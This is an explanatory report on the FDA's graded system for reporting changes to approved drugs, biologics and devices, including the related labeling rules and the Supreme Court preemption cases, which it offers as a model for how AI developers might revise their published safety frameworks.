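# Tiered change notification for approved drugs and medical devices, and its use as a model for revising AI safety policies

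## Why changes to an approved product are graded

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new drugs and higher-risk medical devices companies may sell in the United States. Each approval covers one product, made in a specified way and sold with specified instructions. Products rarely stay the same after approval, because suppliers close, machines wear out, chemists find cleaner ways to make the active ingredient, and doctors report side effects that the trials missed. FDA therefore lets companies change approved products, but it grades the changes by the harm they could do and requires companies to report riskier ones earlier.

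The scheme is relevant to AI safety policies because the companies that write those policies can also rewrite them. Several developers of advanced AI have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. A graded rule might let developers fix these policies quickly while still giving outsiders notice before any loosening takes effect.

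### What an approval fixes

A drug approval sets the formula, manufacturing process, specifications and labeling, all of which come from the company's application. Under the U.S. Code (2020), nobody may put a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application, which must contain full reports of the safety and effectiveness studies, a list of the drug's components, a statement of its composition and a description of how the company makes it.

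Federal regulations require much more. *Content and format of an NDA*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), lists what a new drug application (NDA) must contain. The company has to describe how it synthesizes and purifies the active ingredient, give every manufacturer's name and address, list the checks it runs during production, and supply data on how long the product keeps. It must also submit the production record for each batch used in the main stability studies or in studies of how the body absorbs the drug. Those records link the test results to one documented way of making the product.

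A specification sets a quality standard for a material by stating a test, the procedure for running it, and the result that counts as a pass. FDA's *Supplements and Other Changes to an Approved Application* (1999), the proposal that led to the present rule, gives "not more than 1 percent" and a color of white to off-white as examples of passing results. Labeling is the information supplied with the drug, including its uses, warnings and directions. The company must annotate its proposed text to show which data support each statement. FDA's *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations* (1985), which rewrote the drug rules and introduced the graded system, describes the labeling as the standard by which the agency judges whether a drug is safe and effective. Labeling matters to that judgment because the same tablet may be safe at one dose and dangerous at another.

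A company may, for example, name alternative suppliers or test procedures in its application and later switch between them without asking FDA. The eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* requires the company to notify FDA about each change in each condition established in the application, beyond the variations the application already allows. The last approved version is therefore the baseline for judging a change.

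FDA approves a drug only if it concludes that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the intended use. The company must show that the drug is safe and effective and that it can make the drug to federal quality standards, according to FDA's consumer guide to the words "FDA approved". The agency's experts evaluate the results of the company's own laboratory, animal and human tests. Devices reach the market by more than one route, and the route determines how strong the baseline is as evidence.

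Most moderate-risk devices, such as dialysis equipment and many catheters, need only clearance through a premarket notification called a 510(k). The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, meaning that it is as safe and effective. According to FDA's *Device Approvals and Clearances*, the notification must reach the agency at least 90 days before marketing, unless the device is exempt. Most low-risk devices, such as elastic bandages and tongue depressors, are exempt.

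Premarket approval (PMA) is the strictest route. According to FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, it applies to devices that support or sustain life, that matter greatly in preventing impairment of health, or that may pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury. Mechanical heart valves and implantable infusion pumps are typical examples. The manufacturer must supply valid scientific evidence that its own device is safe and effective for its intended use, because equivalence to an older device is not enough. When a heart valve is changed, the issue is therefore whether the valve's own evidence still applies to it, whereas for a cleared catheter the issue is whether the device is still as close to its predecessors as FDA found it to be.

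### The case against reviewing everything, and against reviewing nothing

Before 1985, FDA required prior approval for every change in the conditions of a drug's approval, except a few listed in the regulations. Several consumer comments on the rewrite of those regulations asked FDA to require prior approval for every change, without exception, as a guarantee of safety.

FDA gave the example of a company that removes an ingredient used only to color a pill. The change is unlikely to make the pill less safe or less effective, so reviewing it beforehand would do little to protect patients. Reviews also take up staff time and delay changes. FDA generally took supplements (the filings that propose or announce a change) in the order they arrived, and they competed for reviewers with applications for important new drugs. Meanwhile, a company might be unable to use the only factory still open to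 it after an accident, or to adopt a technical advance that would greatly reduce its costs. Waiting does the most harm when the change is an improvement. Some changes to tests and controls give greater assurance that a drug has its stated strength and purity, and the older rules already let companies make these as soon as they filed a supplement. FDA kept that provision because it saw a public health benefit in such changes, but refused to extend it to changes that only kept assurance at the same level.

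Some comments from industry instead urged FDA to permit any manufacturing change without prior approval, provided the company had validated it by procedures the agency already accepted. Factories, after all, already had to follow current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), the general rules on how to run a drug plant, and test their output. Another comment argued that a company should be free to move production if the method stayed the same and the finished drug still met every specification.

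FDA's reply is better argued. Good manufacturing practice sets minimum standards for preventing contamination and ensuring that a drug has the identity and strength on its label. Meeting them does not show that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Passing the existing tests also does not prove that the drug is unchanged, because a company writes its specifications for a particular process. A new route of synthesis can leave different impurities. Limits on specific impurities are normally based on their known toxicity, and the old tests may not detect the new ones. A change of process or plant can also alter the size or crystal form of the drug's particles, which can change how much of the drug reaches the patient's bloodstream.

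Some of the risks are less obvious. If a multi-dose vial of an injectable medicine is made larger, nurses will pierce its stopper more often before it is empty, which may harm the contents. FDA let companies remove a color from a drug and report it later, but required its approval for adding one, because a new color may affect the drug's stability.

In these replies FDA reasoned from chemistry and pharmacology and gave no count of patients injured by unreviewed changes, but its reasoning is still hard to refute. If a company could make any change that passed its own tests, a series of changes, each harmless on its own, could produce a drug that no clinical trial had examined, sold under an approval based on trials of the original. FDA said it had a duty to ensure that the marketed drug did not differ from the approved one, because otherwise the agency's conclusions about safety and effectiveness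 would no longer apply.

### From the 1985 rewrite to the 2004 rule

The 1985 rule created three reporting mechanisms for drugs. A company needed prior approval for a change that could affect FDA's earlier conclusions about safety and effectiveness. For a second group of changes, it filed a supplement but could make the change at the same time. Any change the rule did not list as needing a supplement went into an annual report. This reversed the default in the earlier regulations, which had required prior approval for all but a few listed changes.

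The reform was cautious. FDA first proposed to exempt more changes from prior approval, but after reviewing its own practice it kept the requirement for several of them, including new procedures for reprocessing a batch that had failed its tests and changes in the synthesis of the active ingredient. It expected the final rule to cut the number of manufacturing supplements needing prior approval by about 20 percent. It forecast that fewer supplements would save $1.6 million for new drugs and another $1.6 million for generics, amounts small enough to suggest that the main benefit was time.

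Two comments had proposed something in between, a supplement that would take effect after 30 or 60 days unless FDA objected. The agency refused, arguing that such a deadline would force reviewers to put aside older and perhaps more important filings whose sponsors could do nothing without approval. Twelve years later, in July 1997, FDA changed course and included a supplement with a 30-day wait in its revised rules for biological products, such as vaccines.

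By then the agency also had better grounds for deciding which changes were risky. During the 1990s it sponsored research at the University of Maryland and other universities to find out which changes in chemistry and manufacturing affected the performance of immediate-release tablets and capsules. FDA combined those data with its experience of thousands of supplements and issued guidance that sorted changes by whether their potential to affect quality was minor, moderate or major. The experiments covered only this type of product, so grading for others relied more on reviewers' judgment.

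Congress wrote the approach into law in November 1997, in the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act. The Act's new section 506A, now codified in the U.S. Code as *Manufacturing changes*, requires prior approval for a major change, defined as one with "substantial potential to adversely affect" a drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency as these bear on safety or effectiveness. For other manufacturing changes, FDA can require a supplement and a 30-day wait before distribution, allow distribution as soon as it receives the supplement, or accept a report afterwards. During the 30-day wait, FDA can tell the company that the change needs approval after all.

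The final rule implementing section 506A took effect on June 22, 2004. Many commenters had complained that the draft contradicted the Act's intent. They said Congress had wanted few major changes and less paperwork, while FDA was adding categories and documents. FDA answered in the Federal Register that the rule would reduce the number of supplements needing approval and that the statute gave it wide discretion. The statute's wording supports FDA on the number of major changes. Section 506A itself defines the major category broadly, counting any change in a drug's formulation or specifications as major unless FDA grants an exemption.

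Both the statute and the rule also give FDA discretion to move a type of change from major to non-major, or back, by issuing guidance instead of rewriting the regulation. This is useful because a change may prove more or less risky than it first appeared once manufacturers have more experience with it. The flexibility leaves companies with somewhat less certainty, so FDA promised to publish its current view of specific changes to help them plan.

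### Three tiers, and a fourth class that nobody reports

The category of a change depends on its potential for harm, which the company must judge in advance. The current drug rule distinguishes changes with a substantial, moderate or minimal potential for an adverse effect on the product. A lighter category delays FDA's review of the evidence, but the company must still gather it. Even for a minimal change, the company must assess the effects before it distributes the altered drug and include the data in its annual report.

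Drug and device rules use different names for their filings, so this report uses common terms for both. In the prior-approval tier, the company waits for the regulator's consent before making the change. In the notify-first tier, the company gives notice before or when it makes the change, and may proceed unless the regulator stops it. For drugs, this tier includes both the 30-day supplement and the supplement that takes effect on receipt. In the report-later tier, the company makes the change and tells the regulator afterwards, usually once a year.

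The notify-first tier is also risky for the company, because if FDA later disapproves a manufacturing change that is already in effect, it can order the company to stop distributing drugs made that way. When a commenter in 1985 asked for a guaranteed period to use up existing stock, FDA declined, but it agreed that companies should be able to correct a problem without needless waste where circumstances allowed.

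A fourth class of changes falls below the three tiers. The company records these changes in its own files and never reports them. For drugs, this class covers manufacturing practices that FDA monitors under the CGMP rules but does not ask companies to describe in an application. The 1985 rule gives the example of batch numbering. A company does not have to explain its numbering system in the application, so it does not have to report a change to that system. Some of the data showing that a process or machine works properly also stay at the plant, where FDA can ask to see them. For devices, the equivalent is the letter to file, a company's internal record of why a change did not need a new 510(k).

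How large this unreported class should be has remained in dispute. FDA later held a public meeting on its policy for manufacturing changes. BioPharm International reported that, in announcing the meeting, the agency acknowledged that its policy reflected a desire for "extensive control over virtually every aspect of the manufacturing process". FDA wanted to let companies with strong internal controls make timely, low-risk improvements without its approval. In its coverage, the Pink Sheet, a trade publication, listed ideas that included a narrower definition of a major change and a new category of manufacturing changes that would require no notification.

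## The four reporting categories for drug changes

Section 314.70 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 314.70) governs changes to approved drugs. It sorts them into four reporting categories, two of which belong to the notify-first tier.

| Filing | Potential for an adverse effect | When distribution may start |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval supplement (PAS) | Substantial | When FDA approves the supplement |
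| Changes-being-effected supplement, 30-day (CBE-30) | Moderate | 30 days after FDA receives the supplement, unless FDA objects |
| Changes-being-effected supplement, immediate (CBE-0) | Moderate, and of a kind FDA has designated | When FDA receives the supplement |
| Annual report | Minimal | Once the company has assessed the change |

These tests apply to manufacturing changes. Labeling changes use the same filings but have their own lists in the regulation.

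### What the company must find out first

The relevant harm is an adverse effect on the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency, insofar as these may relate to its safety or effectiveness. FDA's *Changes to an Approved NDA or ANDA* (2004), the guidance that accompanies the rule, gives examples of what these terms cover. Strength includes the measured amount of active ingredient and how consistent that amount is from tablet to tablet. Quality covers physical, chemical and biological properties, such as a tablet's hardness. Purity concerns impurities and substances that form as the drug breaks down. Potency includes bioavailability, which is how much of the drug reaches the bloodstream and how fast.

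The company first checks that every material affected by the change still passes the tests in the approved specification. FDA recommends further testing where the change could have effects those tests would miss. For instance, a chemist might start looking for new impurities with a chromatography profile, which separates the substances in a sample. If an unfamiliar impurity appears, or a familiar one rises above the level that earlier studies supported, toxicology tests may follow. A new container might need tests for chemicals that migrate out of the plastic, or for moisture that gets in.

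Next the company compares material from before and after the change to see whether the two are equivalent, though they need not be identical. Often the company sets an acceptable range of difference beforehand and checks whether the confidence interval for the measured difference falls within it.

If the assessment shows that the change has made the drug worse in any of the five respects, FDA recommends a PAS, whatever category the change would otherwise fall into. FDA gives the example of a process change that would normally go in a CBE-30 but turns out to create a new breakdown product. Even if the company's own procedures show no safety concern, FDA wants to review the evidence before the drug is sold. Good results don't always allow a lighter filing. FDA warns that some process changes have a substantial potential for harm even if the finished drug passes every approved test, and the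 company must still submit those for approval.

### Major changes: prior approval

The regulation, as published in the eCFR, gives a partial list of major changes. Like the statute, it treats changes to the formula or the specifications as major by default, and it specifies that the formula includes inactive ingredients. The list also includes changes in the manufacture of the active ingredient that may alter its impurities, changes in the sterilization method, and switches between types of packaging, such as from a vial to a syringe, that may affect the drug's impurities.

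The lighter reporting categories depend on FDA's confidence in the company's data and factories. Changes to a drug are major if FDA is assessing the validity of its application because of significant questions about the integrity of the data. Moving production of an ordinary tablet to another plant would usually need only a CBE-30, but it needs a PAS if FDA has never inspected the new plant for that type of operation, or if the plant has no satisfactory inspection.

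A PAS must describe the change in detail and name the affected products and manufacturing sites. It must also describe the methods and studies used to assess the change and include the resulting data. For sterilization processes, and for certain products such as proteins made with recombinant DNA, the company also submits its validation protocols and a list of its standard operating procedures. Every supplement also lists all the changes it contains. FDA recommends making this list detailed enough for a reviewer to see quickly whether the company has chosen the right category.

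The company may not distribute the changed drug until FDA approves the supplement. It can ask for faster review for public health reasons, such as a drug shortage, or because delay would cause it extraordinary hardship. FDA is most likely to accept a hardship claim after a fire or another event that the company could not have foreseen and planned for.

### Moderate changes: CBE-30 and CBE-0

A CBE-30 must contain everything in a PAS, plus a full explanation of the basis for the change and the date the company intends to make it. Filing a CBE-30 instead of a PAS therefore shortens the company's wait but reduces its paperwork very little.

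The eCFR gives only a few examples. One is a change in the container and its closure that does not affect the drug's quality. Another, for certain protein drugs, is replacing a machine with one of a different design without changing the process or its operating settings. A third is relaxing or deleting a test to match an official compendium, a published book of quality standards such as the *United States Pharmacopeia* (USP).

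The 2004 guidance makes the CBE-30 category much larger. For finished drugs, FDA puts any change in process, process settings or equipment there unless the guidance places it elsewhere. Changes to the formula or specifications still default to a PAS, which is stricter. The default for an unlisted change therefore depends on which part of the application the change affects.

FDA can designate certain moderate changes for the CBE-0, which lets the company distribute the changed drug as soon as FDA receives the supplement. These include adding a test to a specification, changing methods or controls to better assure the drug's quality, and some labeling changes that strengthen a warning. The eCFR also lists a change in the size or shape of the container for a nonsterile drug that does not come as a tablet, capsule or other solid form.

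The same change can fall into different categories for different products. A new bottle shape for a cough syrup goes in a CBE-0. For tablets, a new bottle shape goes in the annual report if the number of tablets and the type of closure stay the same. For a sterile drug, FDA recommends a PAS because the new shape may affect sterility.

Moving production can fall into any of the four categories. FDA wants a PAS before a company moves production of a metered-dose inhaler to another site, because the packaging controls the patient's dose. Moving an ordinary tablet to a plant with a satisfactory inspection takes a CBE-30. If a company moves only production of the final intermediate (the last substance made before the active ingredient), it files a CBE-0. Moving the step that puts finished bottles into cartons goes in the annual report. Before the 2004 rule, every change of manufacturing site for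 a finished drug needed prior approval.

### Minor changes: the annual report

The eCFR's examples of minor changes include replacing equipment with equipment of the same design and operating principle. They also include extending a drug's expiry date based on full shelf-life data from production batches, if the company collected those data under a protocol in its approved application. Stamping an identifying code into a tablet is also minor, unless the tablet releases its drug slowly or after a delay. The stamp could alter that release, so FDA recommends a PAS for these tablets.

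The company must state in its report that it has assessed the effects of each change. It must describe the change fully, give the date it took effect, and include data from the tests. FDA explained when it issued the final rule that a change takes effect on the day the company alters the approved condition. That may be well before the first changed batch leaves the plant. FDA may first learn of a minor change many months after it takes effect.

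FDA estimated that the 2004 rule would move about 1,283 manufacturing changes from supplements into annual reports. It did not expect the number of annual reports to rise, because companies would add these changes to reports they already had to file.

### How FDA corrects a wrong classification

The company classifies the change first, and how FDA can correct that classification depends on the type of filing. With a prior approval supplement (PAS), the company cannot market the changed drug until FDA has decided.

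FDA has 30 days from receipt of a CBE-30 to block distribution before it starts, on either of two grounds. If FDA tells the company that the change needs prior approval, the company must wait for that approval. If FDA tells it that required information is missing, the company must wait until it has amended the supplement to supply it.

The eCFR describes distribution after those 30 days as taking place "pending approval", so FDA's silence during that period does not count as approval, and the review continues while the changed drug is on sale. FDA's power to stop distribution after disapproving a supplement matters most for a CBE-0, because the changed drug may reach pharmacies before a reviewer has opened the file.

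The 30-day limit has not always worked as written. In *Comments regarding Changes to an Approved NDA or Abbreviated NDA*, the biotechnology trade group BIO complained that FDA, in its letters acknowledging a CBE-30, often promised an answer within 60 days. A company with such a letter could lawfully ship on day 31 without knowing whether FDA considered the filing complete or the category correct. BIO represents companies that benefit from quick answers, and its comment, which cites the rule by its pre-2004 numbering, is evidence only of FDA's practice at that time.

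When a company wrongly reports a change in an annual report, FDA corrects the error after the change has been made. FDA's *CMC Postapproval Manufacturing Changes To Be Documented in Annual Reports* (2014; CMC stands for chemistry, manufacturing and controls) states that the agency will tell the company the change did not belong there, name the correct category and perhaps ask for more information. By then the company may have been selling the changed drug for most of a year. The company must keep its batch records and test data available to FDA on request, for example during an inspection.

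### Moving a change to a lighter category

Under paragraph (a)(3) of the rule, if a regulation or guidance provides a less burdensome way of reporting a change, the company "must" make the change according to that regulation or guidance. FDA guidance is normally only a recommendation, and companies may take another approach if it satisfies the law. The 2004 guidance, however, carries a notice, repeated on many pages, that it is binding where it adjusts reporting categories.

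FDA used this flexibility more cautiously in the 2014 guidance. The number of manufacturing supplements had been rising for several years. FDA reviewed the kinds of changes companies had been submitting and concluded that many posed a low risk to quality and did not need a supplement. It published a list of changes that generally belong in the annual report, and gave the list precedence over its older guidance where the two conflicted.

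Several changes on the 2014 list are now clearly in a lower category than before. Altering the mixing or drying time for an ordinary tablet changes a process setting, which by default had called for a CBE-30, but the list puts it in the annual report. The list also includes adding a test during production, which had fitted the CBE-0 because it gives greater assurance of quality. Two other changes on the list are using a new supplier for an inactive ingredient, provided the ingredient's specification stays the same, and removing the cotton from a pill bottle. FDA still distinguishes sharply between changing a setting and changing a method. A company may report a longer drying time afterwards, but FDA recommends prior approval for switching from drying on oven trays to drying by microwave.

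FDA did not require companies to use the annual report for the changes on its list, writing that the list contained recommendations and did not establish a requirement under paragraph (a)(3). It expects each company to evaluate its change in its own circumstances, and to file a supplement if the potential for harm is more than minimal. This seems sensible, because a longer mixing time that is harmless for most tablets might damage a fragile one, and a strict reading of "must" could lead the company to use the annual report anyway.

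FDA has also relaxed a category by declining to enforce it. The April 2004 rule required a CBE-30 whenever a company relaxed or deleted a test to match a compendium. Companies asked how this applied to changes such as revised compendium entries for inactive ingredients. FDA acknowledged that the wording could be read to require a supplement for every such relaxation or deletion, which would have increased the number of supplements. FDA had not intended that increase. That November, FDA's *Changes to an Approved NDA or ANDA; Specifications* (2004) announced that the agency did not intend to act against companies that put these changes in their annual reports. FDA described this as a way to gain time while it clarified the rule. The CBE-30 requirement is still in the regulation, and the notice is still on FDA's website.

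### Biologics, biosimilars and generics

Biological products have a parallel rule, 21 CFR 601.12. FDA's *Postapproval Manufacturing Changes to Biosimilar and Interchangeable Biosimilar Products* (2026) explains how the rule applies to biosimilars, which are highly similar to a biological product already on the market and have no clinically meaningful differences from it. The four filings and three risk levels are the same as for other drugs.

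The biologics rule is somewhat stricter. Before distributing the changed product, a company must demonstrate through validation or other studies that the change has no adverse effect. For ordinary drugs, FDA proposed in 1999 that companies "validate" the effects of a change, but it replaced the word with "assess" in the final rule. The biologics rule also requires companies to report changes in responsible personnel. If FDA objects to a CBE-30 because information is missing, the company must wait to distribute the product until FDA determines that the filing complies.

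Under the 2026 guidance, FDA may allow a CBE-0 for a biologic if its experience shows that supplements for that type of change are usually complete and contain the right information, and if it has particular assurance that the company has submitted the change properly. A company can provide that assurance by testing the change under a protocol that FDA approved in advance.

Much of the guidance covers how to compare the product made before a change with the product made after it. Even a slight production change can affect a protein's stability, so FDA wants side-by-side tests of enough batches. The maker of a biosimilar generally compares the changed product with its own earlier version and does not have to repeat the comparison with the original brand. This could let the product drift away from the original through a series of small changes. FDA's advice on historical data offers some protection,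 because the agency wants those data to include the batches from the first comparison with the brand and from clinical development, where applicable. A new strength or dosage form that FDA has not yet licensed for the biosimilar will generally need a PAS.

A companion provision applies section 314.70 to generic drugs, which are approved through abbreviated applications called ANDAs. FDA's *Certain Postapproval Requirements and Resources for ANDAs* (2026) reminds companies of this and refers them to the 2004 guidance, which is still the main manual for choosing a category. Each company is responsible for knowing the rules, and FDA has been removing some of these reminders from its approval letters to make the letters shorter.

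### A worked example: one tablet, four changes

A hypothetical company sells an immediate-release tablet and plans four unrelated changes. It wants to use a different binder, the inactive ingredient that holds the pressed powder together. The compendium has raised its limit on water in this tablet from 2 to 3 percent, and the company wants to relax its own limit to match. It wants to narrow the acceptable range for the active ingredient from 95–105 to 97–103 percent of the labeled dose. Finally, it wants to replace a worn-out tablet press with a new one of the same design.

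The new binder needs a PAS because it changes the formula and none of the exceptions in the eCFR covers it. Under the 2014 guidance, a company that kept the old binder and changed only its amount, by no more than 0.5 percent of the tablet's total weight, could report the change in its annual report.

The relaxed water limit goes in a CBE-30 because the company is following a compendium. Without the compendium's revision, relaxing the limit for the finished tablet would be a major change. FDA accepted the less demanding filing because the USP reviews such revisions, and FDA and the public can examine them in general terms. It kept the 30-day wait because FDA would not have considered the revision for this particular tablet. Under the November 2004 notice, the company could probably put the change in its annual report without trouble. But FDA's 2014 list again left out relaxations of this kind,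 so a cautious company would file the CBE-30.

The narrower range for the active ingredient is harder to classify from the regulation alone, which does not mention tightening. A change to a specification is major unless an exception applies, and the closest exception is the CBE-0 for changes in controls that increase assurance of quality. However, FDA's 2004 guidance lists the tightening of acceptance criteria as a minor change. Paragraph (a)(3) gives that listing legal effect, so the change goes in the annual report.

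The regulation's text places the new press in the annual report. For a press of a different design, the company would have to consult the guidance, which makes a CBE-30 the default for equipment changes.

Once the company has assessed the effects of the new press and the narrower range, it can start using both and sell the resulting tablets. It cannot sell tablets with the new binder until FDA approves the PAS, so it keeps making the old formula in the meantime. If the changes were linked, for instance because the new binder held more water and forced the company to revise the limit, FDA would treat them as multiple related changes, and the company would have to work out the category for the combination.

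Suppose that FDA receives the CBE-30 for the water limit on March 1. The company could normally ship tablets under the new limit starting March 31. But on March 23, FDA writes that the change needs prior approval because extra water might speed the breakdown of this active ingredient. The company must now wait until FDA approves the supplement before using the new limit. Meanwhile, it can still sell tablets that meet the old 2 percent limit, but not a batch that measures 2.6 percent.

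FDA might instead write on day 22 that the supplement lacks stability data. The company must then hold back the affected batches until it has amended the supplement. The regulation has no provision for restarting the 30-day wait, so on a literal reading a company that supplied the data on day 26 could still ship on day 30.

If FDA sends no objection by March 31, the company can begin shipping tablets made under the new limit while the review continues. If FDA disapproves the supplement in July, it can order the company to stop distributing the tablets, but by then patients may have been taking them for three months.

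## Why a warning can be strengthened before approval but not weakened

Under Section 314.70, a company that discovers a new risk may add a warning to a drug's labeling as soon as FDA receives its supplement, but it must wait for approval to remove one. Under a similar rule for safety frameworks, an AI developer could add a safeguard immediately but would have to wait before removing one.

### What a company may change on its own

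Labeling changes need a PAS unless the regulation assigns them to another category. The eCFR lists the changes a company may make with a CBE-0 instead, provided they reflect newly acquired information. The company may add or strengthen a warning, precaution, adverse reaction or contraindication (a statement of who should not take the drug). It may also add or strengthen statements about abuse, dependence, psychological effects or overdose, and dosing instructions intended to make the drug safer to use. It may delete claims about the drug's uses or effectiveness that are false, misleading or unsupported.

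| Labeling change | Filing |
|---|---|
| Add or strengthen a warning on new evidence | CBE-0 |
| Delete an unsupported claim of effectiveness | CBE-0 |
| Remove or soften a warning | PAS |
| Add a new use | PAS |
| Strengthen a warning in the Highlights, the summary at the top of the label | PAS, unless FDA waives the rule or asks for a CBE-0 |
| Correct a typing error | Annual report |

Adding a warning and deleting a claim both leave the company claiming less for its drug. After either change, the company must promptly revise its advertising to match the new label.

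A company needs more than a suspicion to add a warning. FDA's *Supplemental Applications Proposing Labeling Changes for Approved Drugs, Biologics, and Medical Devices* (2008), the rule that added the present limits to section 314.70, requires "reasonable evidence" that the drug is causally associated with the hazard. For the list of adverse reactions, "some basis to believe" there is a causal link is enough. FDA explained that causation need not be definitely established. Evidence can be reasonable even if it doesn't show that the drug more likely than not caused the harm.

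The same standard determines when a company must warn. Several commenters wanted a lower bar for voluntary warnings, and the consumer group Public Citizen argued that requiring a warning and allowing one were substantially different. FDA refused because it reads the law as both requiring substantiated warnings and barring unsubstantiated ones, which can themselves be false or misleading. In theory this rules out voluntary warnings, since the evidence either obliges a company to warn or does not allow it to. In practice the line is unclear, as FDA admitted when it told companies in doubt to consult the agency. One commenter feared that companies would use uncertainty about causation as an excuse for delay. FDA answered that a company that fails to update its label risks regulatory action or criminal penalties, though these depend on FDA discovering the failure.

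The information must also be new to FDA, though not necessarily to the company. It has to reveal risks of a different type, or of greater severity or frequency, than the company's earlier submissions did. A new analysis of old data can qualify, such as one that pools several trials, and so can a report that the company has had for years but never sent to the agency. If a company shares data with FDA while they discuss a possible change, and then promptly files a supplement, the data still count as new. Otherwise companies would have a reason to hold data back until the supplement was ready. But a company may not strengthen a warning before approval just because it has changed its mind about evidence that FDA has already considered.

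Because changes to the Highlights need prior approval, a company may have to put a new warning in the full text while leaving it out of the summary, which is the part meant for quick reading. The company also needs prior approval if the new wording would alter a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), a safety program that FDA can require for riskier drugs. For example, if the program requires regular liver tests, the company may strengthen the liver warning at once only if the new wording would not change the testing.

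The manufacturing rules also favor caution. A company can add a quality test without waiting for approval but normally must wait for approval to delete one. Unlike with a stronger warning, the company needs no new information to justify adding a test. This difference makes sense because an unnecessary test mostly costs the company money, whereas an unnecessary warning can change how doctors treat their patients. Device rules favor safety changes less consistently, since a change intended to make a cleared device safer may still need a new 510(k).

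### Who is responsible for an out-of-date label

If a company may strengthen a warning without permission, it has trouble blaming FDA for a weak one. Three Supreme Court cases have depended on this point. In each, patients sued under state law over inadequate warnings, and the company argued that federal law had kept it from giving the warning the patients wanted. This defense is called preemption, because federal law overrides state law where the two conflict.

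The first case concerned Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth that causes gangrene if it enters an artery. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), Diana Levine went to a clinic in April 2000 with a migraine. A physician assistant injected the drug directly into her vein, a method called IV-push, and some of it reached an artery. Doctors amputated her hand and then her forearm, which ended her career as a musician. The label warned of gangrene and amputation, but it did not specifically warn against IV-push. Trial evidence showed that giving the drug through a saline drip almost entirely removes the danger, because the saline does not flow properly if the needle is in the wrong place. A Vermont jury awarded Levine $7.4 million, which the trial court reduced to reflect her settlement with the clinic.

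Wyeth argued that it could not have strengthened the label without breaking federal law, but the Court disagreed by six votes to three. At least 20 earlier Phenergan injections had led to amputations, and Wyeth had known of the first since 1967. Wyeth could have analyzed the accumulating reports and used a CBE-0 to add a stronger warning. The Court held that a manufacturer "bears responsibility for the content of its label at all times". FDA's approval of the old text was no defense without "clear evidence" that the agency would have rejected a stronger one. The trial court had found that neither FDA nor Wyeth gave IV-push more than passing attention.

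The federal government had supported Wyeth, and FDA had argued since 2006 that lawsuits like Levine's interfered with its work. The Court gave FDA's argument little weight because the agency had reversed its longstanding position without a reasoned explanation or a chance for the public to comment. Companies can still argue that they had no newly acquired information to act on, but under *Hickey v Hospira Incorporated* (2024), the manufacturer has the ultimate burden of proving that the information did not qualify for a CBE-0.

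Generic drug makers, by contrast, cannot strengthen a warning before the brand's label changes. The U.S. Supreme Court's *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011) concerned metoclopramide, a digestive drug sold under the brand name Reglan. Long-term use can cause tardive dyskinesia, a severe neurological disorder. Two women who were prescribed Reglan in 2001 and 2002 received the generic version and later sued its makers. FDA told the Court that a generic drug's warnings must always match the brand's. The opinion calls this an ongoing duty of "sameness", as quoted by the Global Health and Human Rights Database. The Court ruled 5–4 for the companies, the Pink Sheet reported. The patients argued that the companies could at least have asked FDA for help in changing the label, but the Court found that a duty to ask, even if it existed, would not save their claims.

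Together, the two cases make a manufacturer's liability depend on whether it could have changed the label without waiting for FDA approval. This is fair to generic makers, who could not have changed the label by themselves, but hard on the patients whose claims failed because they had received the generic version. In response, FDA (2013) proposed to let generic makers use a CBE-0 for new safety information, so that their labels could temporarily differ from the brand's while the agency reviewed the change. FDA withdrew the proposal in December 2018, so a generic maker with worrying evidence must still take it to FDA and wait.

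Neither case settled what happens when a company asks for a warning and FDA refuses. Merck's drug Fosamax treats osteoporosis, a disease that makes bones break easily, but it can also lead to severe breaks of the thighbone called atypical femoral fractures. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019), the original 1995 label did not warn of these fractures, and Merck asked to change it in 2008. Merck used a PAS (Gibson Dunn, 2019), so FDA had to approve the change before Merck could make it. FDA rejected the proposed warning, which referred to stress fractures, in 2009. Two years later, it ordered Merck to warn of atypical femoral fractures instead, according to the law firm Jackson & Campbell.

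Patients who had broken their thighbones sued, and Merck pointed to the 2009 rejection. In *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously defined the "clear evidence" that such a defense requires. The company must show that it fully informed FDA of the reasons for the warning, and that FDA then told the company it would not approve that warning. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the company has shown this. The Court returned the case to the lower courts without deciding whether Merck had met the test.

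Merck won again before the trial judge but lost on appeal in September 2024. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, the Third Circuit found FDA's rejection letter ambiguous. FDA might have doubted that Fosamax caused the fractures, or it might have objected only to calling them "stress fractures." In such a close case, the judges applied a "heavy" presumption against preemption. That presumption is in tension with the 2019 decision as interpreted by SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the Court, which took "clear evidence" to mean an irreconcilable conflict between federal and state law, not a heightened standard of proof.

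The Supreme Court declined to hear Merck's appeal on June 16, 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Fosamax Warning Label Dispute Won’t Get Renewed High Court Look*, 2025), leaving in place a ruling that had revived 1,046 cases (Mealey's, *U.S. Supreme Court Won’t Review Fosamax MDL Ruling On Preemption*, 2025). In the latest count, Tavrn listed 550 pending cases in July 2026, with no test trials scheduled and no general settlement, though Tavrn is a legal technology vendor and its figures deserve some caution.

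The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), an advocacy group that supported Merck, argued that juries should not second-guess FDA about a warning the agency had formally rejected. The argument is strong if FDA rejected the substance of the warning. But earlier in the case, three former FDA officials argued that Merck had sought a warning about a lesser injury, as Citeline reported in *Product Liability Returning To Supreme Court With Government, Former FDA Officials*. If FDA objected only to the wording, Merck could have proposed better wording. On the Third Circuit's reading, a company remains responsible for its label when FDA's refusal is unclear.

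### When FDA orders a warning

FDA had no authority to order a company to change an approved label until 2007, when Congress added section 505(o)(4) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. According to the *Levine* opinion, Congress left out a Senate provision that would have required FDA to preapprove every labeling change, and made clear that companies remain responsible for updating their labels.

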